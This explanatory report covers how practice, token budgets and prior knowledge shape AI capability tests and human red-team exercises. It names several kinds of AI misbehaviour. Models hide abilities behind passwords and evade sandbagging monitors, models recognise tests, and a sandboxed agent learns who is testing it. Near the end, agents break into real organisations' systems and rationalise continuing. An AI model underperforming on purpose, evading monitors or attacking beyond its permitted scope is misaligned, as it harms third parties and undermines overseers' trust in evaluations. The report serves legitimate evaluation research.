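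The auditors also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They proposed making the agents reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before each summary. Epoch refused both changes because it considers managing notes and coping with lost memory part of the ability it wants to measure. An employer might well agree, since an agent that needs reminders to keep good notes is less useful than one that doesn't. But the refusal makes a low score harder to interpret, because an agent may fail to improve due to poor note-keeping that a better harness would fix in a day. Epoch concedes that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

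The auditors and Epoch also disagreed about how the harness should summarize. The auditors wanted one method for every model, while Epoch lets each model use the method its developer supplies, because customers would normally use that one. Epoch still called the auditors' suggestion compelling. Epoch's rule is more useful to customers choosing between finished products, but a researcher who wants to know which model learns best would prefer the auditors' rule, because under Epoch's a company can raise its model's learning score by writing a better summarizer.

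### Scoring the whole learning curve

With a practice period, the evaluator must decide when learning ends and scoring begins. ByteDance Seed's EdgeBench doesn't need this cutoff because it records the agent's score throughout a run of at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, formal mathematics, professional paperwork and games, and human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each.

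The agent works in one container, an isolated environment with the task's files and some tools for checking its own work. Subject to a waiting time, it can submit its work to a separate container, which marks it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The test program also marks the current work at regular intervals without telling the agent, so that the score curve doesn't depend on how often the agent submits. The reported score at any moment is the best so far, so failed experiments take time but don't lower the score.

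In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, but the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Early on, the agent replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency. Later, the feedback showed that its work on the motion of the two black holes was the weakest part, and it concentrated on that. A single score at the end would not have shown how the agent improved.

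ByteDance Seed ran five models three times on every task. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed a *log-sigmoid*, a curve that is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and β controls how abruptly the score rises. For example, a hypothetical agent with a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β equal to 1 scores 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 53 after eight. The second hour adds 10 points, while the twelfth adds less than half a point.

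ByteDance Seed explains this shape by proposing that solving one part of a task helps an agent solve related parts. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little remains to be solved. If x is the share of the attainable score already reached, the rate of progress in logarithmic time is proportional to x(1 − x), and solving that equation gives the curve above. The team notes that the pattern can fail when one bottleneck blocks everything else.

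The fit is very close, with an R² of at least 0.997 for each model (1 would be perfect). Many three-parameter formulas would also fit closely, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging 134 of them produces a smooth curve. ByteDance Seed tried three other S-shaped formulas, and their typical errors were 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point, which is more impressive than the close fit. This works only for averages. On individual tasks, agents stalled for hours and then improved suddenly, so a company could not use the curve to forecast one agent's progress at one job.

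A rising best-so-far score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because repeated attempts can raise it by luck alone. ByteDance Seed tested this on 17 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. One continuous 12-hour run reached an average of 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is the benefit of keeping earlier work and feedback.

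How much would an evaluator have missed by stopping early? The average scores on all 134 tasks give some idea:

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models improved a good deal after the second hour, but their ranking never changed, so runs ten hours shorter would have been enough to identify the best one.

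Agents that score alike on their first attempt can be far apart two hours later, which is the main claim behind practice periods. ByteDance Seed picked 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 started at about the same level, close to 7 points out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5 gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which was released 221 days earlier. A fit to the leading models suggests that this learning speed doubled about every three months. Because the team chose the tasks for their similar starting scores, we can't use the results to estimate how often first-attempt scores are misleading.

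EdgeBench is weaker evidence about learning a workplace. The agent is scored on the same task it has been practising, often after many rounds of feedback from the hidden marking system. Some of its improvement may come from adjusting the work to suit that system. Even the genuine improvement might not help with the next task, just as an auditor who spends 12 hours perfecting one report may not become better at audits in general.

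### Exploring before any goal is known

Agents in EBR-bench and EdgeBench know during practice what kind of result they are after. New employees often get a few days to look around before they get a task, but it is less obvious that an agent would benefit from exploring without one. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that, under strict conditions, such exploration can prepare an agent for any goal.

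Their environment has S states, and in each state the agent can choose among A actions. Each action moves it to another state with a fixed probability, and an attempt ends after H steps. During exploration the agent receives no points. Afterwards somebody gives it a reward function, a rule that sets how many points each action earns in each state, and the agent must produce a plan from its records without acting again.

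The agent sets itself the goal of reaching each state and practises getting there as reliably as possible. States it could hardly ever reach don't matter, because they can't contribute much to any score. The agent then picks among these practised routes at random, tries the available actions along the way, and records where each one leads. From these records it builds a table of estimated probabilities, and when it is given the real goal, it uses the table to calculate the best plan. With high probability, the plan's expected score is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best possible. The same records can be used for any number of goals.

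Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of practice attempts this takes grows in proportion to

S² × A × (a power of H) ÷ ε²

Doubling the number of states, S, quadruples the practice an agent needs, and so does halving the permitted error. If the agent knows its goal from the start, the practice it needs grows with S instead of S², because it only has to learn how good each action is for that goal, rather than everywhere the action might lead. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the S² growth when the goal is unknown, so in an environment with 100 states, the agent needs roughly 100 times as much practice as it would if it knew the goal.

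The guarantee depends on several assumptions that workplaces don't satisfy. The agent must always be able to tell which state it is in, every attempt must begin with a reset, and the environment must behave the same way in the test as it did in practice. The eventual goal must be an exact scoring rule, whereas a manager might only ask for a careful audit. The number of states is an even bigger obstacle. If each of the 775 files in the pharmaceutical company could be either edited or unedited, the shared drive would have 2⁷⁷⁵ states, a number with 234 digits, and no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

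Language models get around this by guessing. Their training data covers a good deal about offices, so they can look first at the folders that usually matter and ignore most of the rest. This makes a short exploration worthwhile, but it removes the guarantee. A wrong guess can leave the agent worse off, as happened with the law firm's files in Samuel and colleagues' experiments.

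## Practice in tests for dangerous capabilities

Employers let an agent practise to find out how good it will become at its job. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, want to know how much harm a model could do. A company whose test underrates an AI auditor misses out on a useful tool, but a developer whose test underrates a model's hacking ability may release the model without the safeguards it needs. On this view, a test should allow the model at least as much preparation as a capable misuser could give it.

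METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, gives three reasons for this in its guidelines on elicitation. Someone might steal a model, or download one with published weights, and retrain it. Even if nobody can retrain the model, many users will try clever prompts and tools. A developer might also have altered the model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

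Misusers can get a strong model without stealing one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that two leading downloadable models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*Updates on AISI's work*). Misusers can then improve such a model with better prompts, tools and harnesses. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

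### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

In METR's procedure, as in the International Network's guidance, evaluators tune the agent on one set of tasks, the *development tasks*, and score it on another. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) recommends its own public tasks as a starting point for development.

The evaluators first *fine-tune* the model, training its weights a little further, until it follows instructions and uses tools reliably. They also build a harness that at least lets it reason in steps, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its memory. Then they run the agent on the development tasks and read the records to find out why it failed.

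METR distinguishes three kinds of failure. A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability, and the same easy fix would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on some tasks but hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but if it stops checking, it will make more mistakes on other tasks.

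The evaluators repair what they can and run the tasks again. They stop when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. Then they freeze the agent's prompts, tools and weights and run it on the held-out tasks.

METR makes an exception to the freeze. If a spurious failure appears during a scored attempt, the evaluators may fix it and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. The exception is reasonable because someone misusing the model could easily make the same repair, but it leaves a lot to the evaluators' judgement. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that they will overestimate the model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. METR's review procedure mainly guards against underestimating the model. Evaluators must explain every remaining failure, so that an outsider can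 check that they didn't leave an easily fixed one in place to keep the score low.

Evaluators can also compare the agent's scores on the development and held-out tasks. If it does much better on the development tasks, they may have fitted it too closely to those tasks. METR suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version, to see whether tuning has made the agent worse at new tasks.

METR called these guidelines informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation with them when it published them.

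### Models that refuse or hold back

Prompts and tools may not be enough to bring out an ability that a model has learned to hide. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to reveal an ability only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. When they instead hid the ability with a technique called circuit-breaking, only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse succeeded. They therefore recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever possible and otherwise combine several prompting techniques.

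Extra practice won't reveal an ability that a model is deliberately hiding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could evade monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance.

Developers can also leave abilities undeveloped. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, so the model's cyber scores reflect general ability. Someone who obtained the weights could train the model for those tasks.

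OpenAI deals with refusals in two ways. For the most severe biological threats, it tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. In tests of whether a model could help a novice cause a known kind of harm, it counts each refusal as a correct answer. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63% before refusals were counted as correct and 90% after. The warning threshold was 80%, so whether Astra passed it depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. The higher figure is an upper limit, because Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

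Some of OpenAI's tests also include practice data. In one, the model receives laboratory results for 5,000 variants of a virus's protein shell and has to predict how well 1,100 others will assemble. The correlation between Astra's ranking and the real one was 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. This result is more reassuring than it would be if the model had had no examples to learn from.

### Cyber ranges and token budgets

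UK AISI tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to take over step by step. It built one, The Last Ones, to resemble a company's network. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. *It was in the system card*,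 a post by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes a later UK AISI result of 8 in 10 on The Last Ones for Claude Opus 5.

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. But even one success shows that the model can do the task.

These agents did not practise before the scored attempts, but each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which left plenty of room to explore the network, make mistakes and recover. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On its shorter cyber tasks, UK AISI often stops agents at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. If it had used that limit here, it would have concluded that no model could take over the network.

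Bigger budgets also help on shorter tasks. UK AISI estimated that a leading model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased this to roughly 14 hours. In a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with the higher limit costs around $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford.

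High scores on the ranges may still overstate the danger. UK AISI points out that the ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to check how an agent succeeded before counting the success.

Evaluators must also decide which hints to allow. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI uses, the agent must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. This setup reasonably imitates a criminal who studies a published security update and attacks people who haven't installed it. Hints can matter a good deal, as Epoch AI's strategy guide did in the board game. Evaluators face the same choice when they decide what a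 red team (people or agents hired to attack a system) may know in advance.

### One attempt, ten attempts and practised attempts

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated network on a fresh attempt. After practising on other networks, it has a 30% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt.

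| | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 10% | 65% |
| After practice on other networks | 30% | 97% |

A report could therefore put the risk from the same model at 10% or 97%. The right figure depends on the attacker's situation. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm and the company shuts the attacker out, the single-attempt column applies. A serious attacker would have practised elsewhere first, so the risk in that case is 30%. If nobody is watching, the attacker can keep trying, and the risk is 97%. The 10% figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't practise and tries only once.

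Evaluators should run the ten attempts instead of calculating the result from an average. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance on half of all networks and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 10%, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen network would succeed only 45% of the time, because repetition doesn't help where the agent lacks a necessary skill. In Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Both figures are useful, but the second would matter more to an attacker with time to retry.

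### Practising on the target itself

If developers spend weeks tuning an agent on one network and it then breaks in nine times out of ten, the result is good evidence that it can break into this network, but not that it would break into 90% of networks. Evidence about the one network may be all the evaluator needs if that network also exists outside the test.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the released browser's protections. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

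In effect, Astra had practised on an easier copy of its target. This doesn't weaken the finding, since a criminal can download the same browser and practise on it for as long as they like. One working attack would endanger everyone who uses the browser, even if Astra could not attack any other program.

The argument is much weaker for a target like The Last Ones, which exists only for testing. Success after rehearsing there would show only that the agent can take over a network nobody uses. Attackers can't normally rehearse inside a real company's network, although they might build a rough copy. To estimate the danger to companies in general, an evaluator needs to test the agent on networks it hasn't seen.

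Recalled answers raise a similar problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then got in through a different flaw it recalled from its training data. An old attack like this could still work on a computer without recent updates, but it is weak evidence of Astra's ability to attack up-to-date software. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

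### How much practice is enough?

Critics can object that "as much practice as an attacker could obtain" has no natural limit. An attacker could always try one more prompt, buy more computing time or train the model for another month. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If costs rose in proportion, ten doublings from the $10 run would cost about $10,000, which a criminal group could afford, and twenty would cost about $10 million, which a government could afford. Evaluators can't test at budgets that large, especially since they need many tasks and repeated attempts, while an attacker may need only one success.

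One reply is to specify the attacker. UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. OpenAI's biological thresholds also distinguish people by expertise. "High" concerns help for novices with known threats, while "Critical" includes help for experts in developing new ones. A test can then estimate what an attacker with fixed resources could do, such as a small criminal group using the model for a month. Evaluators may choose the wrong attackers, but readers can see which ones they chose.

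UK AISI also wants to find "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. This works where performance levels off, as it did on a test of medical conversations. It doesn't yet work for the most worrying results, because Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens.

Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. This figure usually falls as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises again when the extra money goes mostly to hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for attackers who want value for money, but an attacker with a very valuable target may be willing to pay far more.

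METR accepts that nobody can prove a model has no hidden potential, because another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works dramatically better within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to make the model much better, and that they have left a sufficient safety margin. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes related provisions for external review of the company's risk reports.

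No amount of testing can therefore establish a model's maximum ability, as the objection says, but that is a poor reason to test with less preparation, which would only make the underestimate worse. A result is useful when evaluators specify the attacker and budget it applies to and report whether performance was still rising when the test ended. It also needs updating as computing gets cheaper, because a criminal may be able to afford in a few years what only a government can afford today.

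### When practice spoils a test of behaviour

Evaluators also test how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it will deceive its user or break rules to finish a task. The international network NAAIMES (2026) calls these *propensity evaluations* and lists them separately from capability tests. Practice can make the results of propensity evaluations misleading, because an agent that behaves honestly after rehearsing an honesty test may only have recognized the test. If an agent passes a hacking test after rehearsing it, the result still shows that it can hack that target.

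*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when they were assistants to researchers in a simulated AI company. It also measured whether the models could tell such tests from real use. If a model can, its good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

An agent that explores its environment can discover that it is being tested. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent in an isolated test environment that worked out the institute's name, the identity of a person running the system and a timeline of some of its research, despite the institute's initial precautions. A few days of free exploration might help an auditor find the right files, but in a test of behaviour the agent could also use that time to learn who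 is testing it.

Familiar scenarios are another risk. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail and other crimes. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The scenarios were many variants of three basic stories, so Anthropic expected that the model recognized them even when it didn't write this down. This inference was cautious, since a developer has little to gain from withholding a good result.

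Models recognised more often in 2026 that they were being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage and found signs that it recognised the tests in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it could reason. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it is being graded, evaluators can treat its results much like contaminated ones.

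Recognising a test could make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which simulated internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the test would exaggerate the danger. That explanation is not very comforting, though, because models from other developers have attacked real systems after deciding they were simulated.

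A practical answer is to keep behaviour tests unfamiliar and realistic. OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned them during training. It also had Astra continue 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents, and found signs that Astra recognized the test in 9.6% of them. That is far below Apollo's figures, although the two organizations' methods differ. When OpenAI excluded cases where either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than its predecessor. This makes it less likely that recognition alone explains the improvement, but it remains possible because a model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning.

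## Prior access in red-team exercises

Long before anyone tested AI agents, companies and armed forces were deciding how much a mock attacker may know in advance. In a *red-team exercise*, a red team attacks an organization with its permission while a blue team defends it. The organization wants to know whether a real attacker would succeed, so the result depends on how well the red team prepared, just as a test of a model's hacking ability depends on how well the model prepared. Human defenders add a complication because they may have practised too.

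Red-team exercises normally include *reconnaissance*, or gathering information about a target before attacking it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that tests from outside an organization often begin with a search of public records. A real intruder would probably start there, and an organization that reveals too much in public has a weakness the test should find. An exercise that leaves too little time for reconnaissance will make the organization look safer than it is.

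### None, partial and full knowledge

Security testers usually distinguish three levels of prior knowledge. In a *black-box* test they start with no inside information. In a *grey-box* test the organization gives them some, such as an outline of its main systems. In a *white-box* test they get full details, including design documents and source code.

| Prior knowledge | If the testers get in | If the testers fail |
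|---|---|---|
| None | An outsider with similar time and skill could do it too | Weak evidence of safety, because more reconnaissance might have been enough |
| Partial | Someone with that information could do it, such as a dishonest employee | Better evidence of safety against attackers who know no more than that |
| Full | A weakness exists, though an outsider might never find it | The best evidence of safety, within the limits of the testers' time and skill |

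Scarfone and colleagues also classify tests by where the testers start. Internal testers play a trusted employee or an intruder who has already got past the outer defences, and their access can range from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. If the same people do both internal and external tests, they usually do the external test first, because bringing inside knowledge to it would "reduce the validity of the test".

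An organization decides separately whether to tell its defenders about the test. In an *overt* test the IT staff know about the attack, and in a *covert* test only senior managers do. Overt tests are cheaper, less risky and more common. Covert tests give a better idea of everyday security, because nobody is on special alert, but they uncover fewer weaknesses. An organization can also combine a covert test with a white-box one, giving the attackers full knowledge of the defences without warning the IT staff.

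### A TIBER-EU test from start to finish

The European Central Bank (ECB) covertly tests banks and other financial firms on their live systems. EU law requires such tests at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure.

Preparation takes up to six months. After an authority notifies the bank, the bank forms a small *control team* to run the test. Only this team and top management may know about it. The rest of the bank's staff and its outside suppliers count as the blue team, and the control team must keep them out of the planning and the test. The control team then chooses the critical functions to test, normally no more than ten, and sets at least one *flag*, or target, for each system that supports them.

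Next, an outside company spends four to six weeks gathering *threat intelligence*. It studies who might attack the bank and how those attackers usually work, and it looks for anything an attacker could learn about the bank, including leaked information. The bank adds a business and technical overview of each system in the test. The company uses this material to propose scenarios, and the control team selects at least three.

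The red team takes two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan and then has at least 12 weeks to carry it out. If one approach fails, the testers must devise another. They meet the control team every week, and if an employee notices them, the control team looks for a way to continue without revealing the test. The blue team learns about the exercise only after the attack ends. Both teams then write reports and replay the attack together. Nobody passes or fails, because the ECB wants the bank to learn from its weaknesses.

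Even 12 weeks may be less than a real attacker would spend, since some prepare for months. The ECB partly makes up for the missing practice time by allowing *leg-ups*, which are access or information that the control team gives the testers when they get stuck. The control team must log each leg-up and should not hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

The log matters because a leg-up changes what the result shows. Suppose testers spend six weeks failing to enter a bank's network, then receive an employee's access and reach the payment system three weeks later. They have shown that someone already inside can reach the payment system, but not that an outsider could. A report that left out the leg-up would make the bank look much easier to break into.

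The ECB's rule allows sharing only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can check what an attacker would have found after another six months. The bank also decides how much to share, so a bank that wants a reassuring result can share very little, although in the ECB's experience banks that share more get more out of the test.

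### Locked Shields and prepared defenders

Locked Shields is an annual exercise run by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, and its defenders know exactly when the attack will begin. The centre's announcement, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), describes 16 teams defending the infrastructure of a fictional country against about 8,000 attacks over two days. Each team plays a rapid reaction force sent to help an ally.

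The teams also get time to prepare. Three days before the 2026 exercise, Spain's Defence Staff (EMAD) announced that a familiarisation phase had ended, in *The ‘Locked Shields 2026’ exercise concludes its familiarisation phase* (2026). Technicians and other experts had spent a week preparing. EMAD did not specify how much of the network they could explore, and CCDCOE did not mention the phase in its announcement. Ottis, who has helped to run the exercise throughout its history, does state in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (2024) that all teams start under identical conditions.

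Organizers and participants both think preparation matters. *Locked Shields 2013* (Kasak, 2013) lists it among the key factors in success. That year, the teams took over networks full of outdated software and malware that had been planted in advance. Kasak also reported that the defenders improved every year, so that well-known free attack tools no longer worked against them without customization. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) draws on interviews with members of four of the 18 teams from 2024 and found that insufficient preparation had been a problem. Neither source shows how many points a week of familiarization adds, because no team went without it for comparison.

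The familiarization is easy to justify for training, because a team that spent most of its two days finding out which server did what would get little practice at stopping attacks. Real defenders usually know their own networks well, so even after a week of familiarization, these teams may still know less about their network than a company's regular staff would.

Maennel (2017) points out in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* that Locked Shields is also a competition and an assessment. According to Ottis, the red team follows a campaign plan with timed objectives that the organizers fix in advance. This makes the ranking fairer, since every team faces much the same campaign, but it also limits how far the attackers can adapt to one team's weaknesses. A high score is good evidence that a team can handle two very busy days, but weaker evidence that it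 would notice a quiet intrusion during normal operations. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, many real campaigns last for years, which a short exercise can't easily imitate.

The organizers also rehearse. In March 2026, employees of the software company Dynatrace took part in the Partners' Run, a final rehearsal in which 16 blue teams helped check the environment and scenarios. Evaluators of AI agents could similarly have one agent look for faults in a test environment before a different agent takes the test, so that the agent they score doesn't see the scenarios early.

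### Why practice by attackers and defenders counts differently

A failed attack is stronger evidence that an organization is secure when the attackers were well prepared. It is weaker evidence when the defenders had rehearsed the same scenario, since they may have stopped the attack only because they knew what was coming.

Suppose the pharmaceutical company from earlier sections wants to know whether an intruder could change its suppliers' bank details. Its defences are either sound or weak, and before the exercise the company considers the two equally likely. The chances of a successful attack in the table are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

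| Exercise | Attack succeeds if defences are sound | Attack succeeds if defences are weak | Attack fails: chance that defences are sound | Attack succeeds: chance that defences are weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared attackers, ordinary defenders | 1% | 30% | 59% | 97% |
| Prepared attackers, ordinary defenders | 10% | 80% | 82% | 89% |
| Prepared attackers, rehearsed defenders | 1% | 20% | 55% | 95% |

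Before a red-team exercise, a company is 50% confident that its defences are sound. With prepared attackers and defenders who have not rehearsed the scenario, the attack fails 90% of the time if the defences are sound and 20% of the time if they are weak. A failed attack therefore raises the company's confidence to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20), or 82%. If the defenders have rehearsed the scenario, the same attackers fail 80% of the time even against weak defences. A failed attack then raises the company's confidence only to 55%, so the company learns almost nothing from an expensive exercise.

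A successful attack is most alarming when the attackers had little preparation or the defenders had a lot, because the company can't blame the result on the attackers being better prepared.

Giving the attackers more help doesn't always make the test more informative. If the company gave them the password to the payment system, they would succeed whether its defences were sound or weak, so the company would learn nothing about those defences. The ECB has a similar worry about letting a bank's own employees act as the red team. They know what the bank can detect, so their success may exaggerate the danger from outsiders. Their failure would be reassuring if they had tried hard, but they may have reasons to hold back against their employer.

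Defenders can practise in ways that don't weaken a finding of safety. If the company's staff train on other attacks and get better at spotting intruders in general, they will still have that skill when a real attack comes. They will also still know their own network. Advantages they would have only in the exercise, such as knowing the date or having already seen the attack, do spoil the evidence.

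### Red-teaming an AI system

When people red-team an AI system, they try to make it misbehave, and the model and its filters are the defenders. The developer prepares them by training the model to refuse harmful requests and adjusting the filters. If this training includes the attacks that the red team will later use, the system has practised against them before the exercise.

Suppose a developer tests an assistant with 1,000 stored attack messages and it fails to resist ten of them, a failure rate of 1%. The developer had trained the assistant on 800 of those messages, and all ten failures were among the other 200, so it failed on 5% of the attacks it had not seen. The 5% figure is the better estimate of how often it would fail against new attacks, though it may still be too low, because stored messages are fixed, while a person who gets a refusal can try something else.

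Fixed attacks, like the campaign plan in Locked Shields, are still useful for comparing systems. If every model faces the same messages and no developer has seen them, differences in score are easy to interpret. But supporting a claim that a system is safe requires attackers who adapt to it, as TIBER-EU testers must when an approach fails. After the test, the developer should see the successful attacks to fix the weaknesses. Rerunning those attacks can then show whether the repairs worked, but the next test of general safety will need new ones.

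As in tests of hacking ability, the red team should get as many attempts as a real attacker would. If a company closes an account after several suspicious requests, the testers should face the same limit, or they should at least report how many accounts they used.

Information about the safeguards can save the testers a lot of time, and leg-ups are useful too. If an outer filter blocks everything the testers send for two weeks, they learn nothing about how the model behind it would respond. The evaluator can switch the filter off and let them continue, as long as the report separates the results with the filter from those without it. This goes further than the ECB's rules allow, but a bank's security controls protect live systems, while an evaluator can remove a filter from a test copy without endangering anyone.

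### When agents under test reached real systems

An AI agent can also be the attacker, and it may do real harm if the test environment isn't properly closed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cyber tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

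Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organization and stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

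In July Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The experiments support this conclusion better than the model's own statements could, though Anthropic describes its evidence about the model's internal state as weak.

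In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate on the real internet could be different, as with Astra's attacks in UK AISI's exercises.

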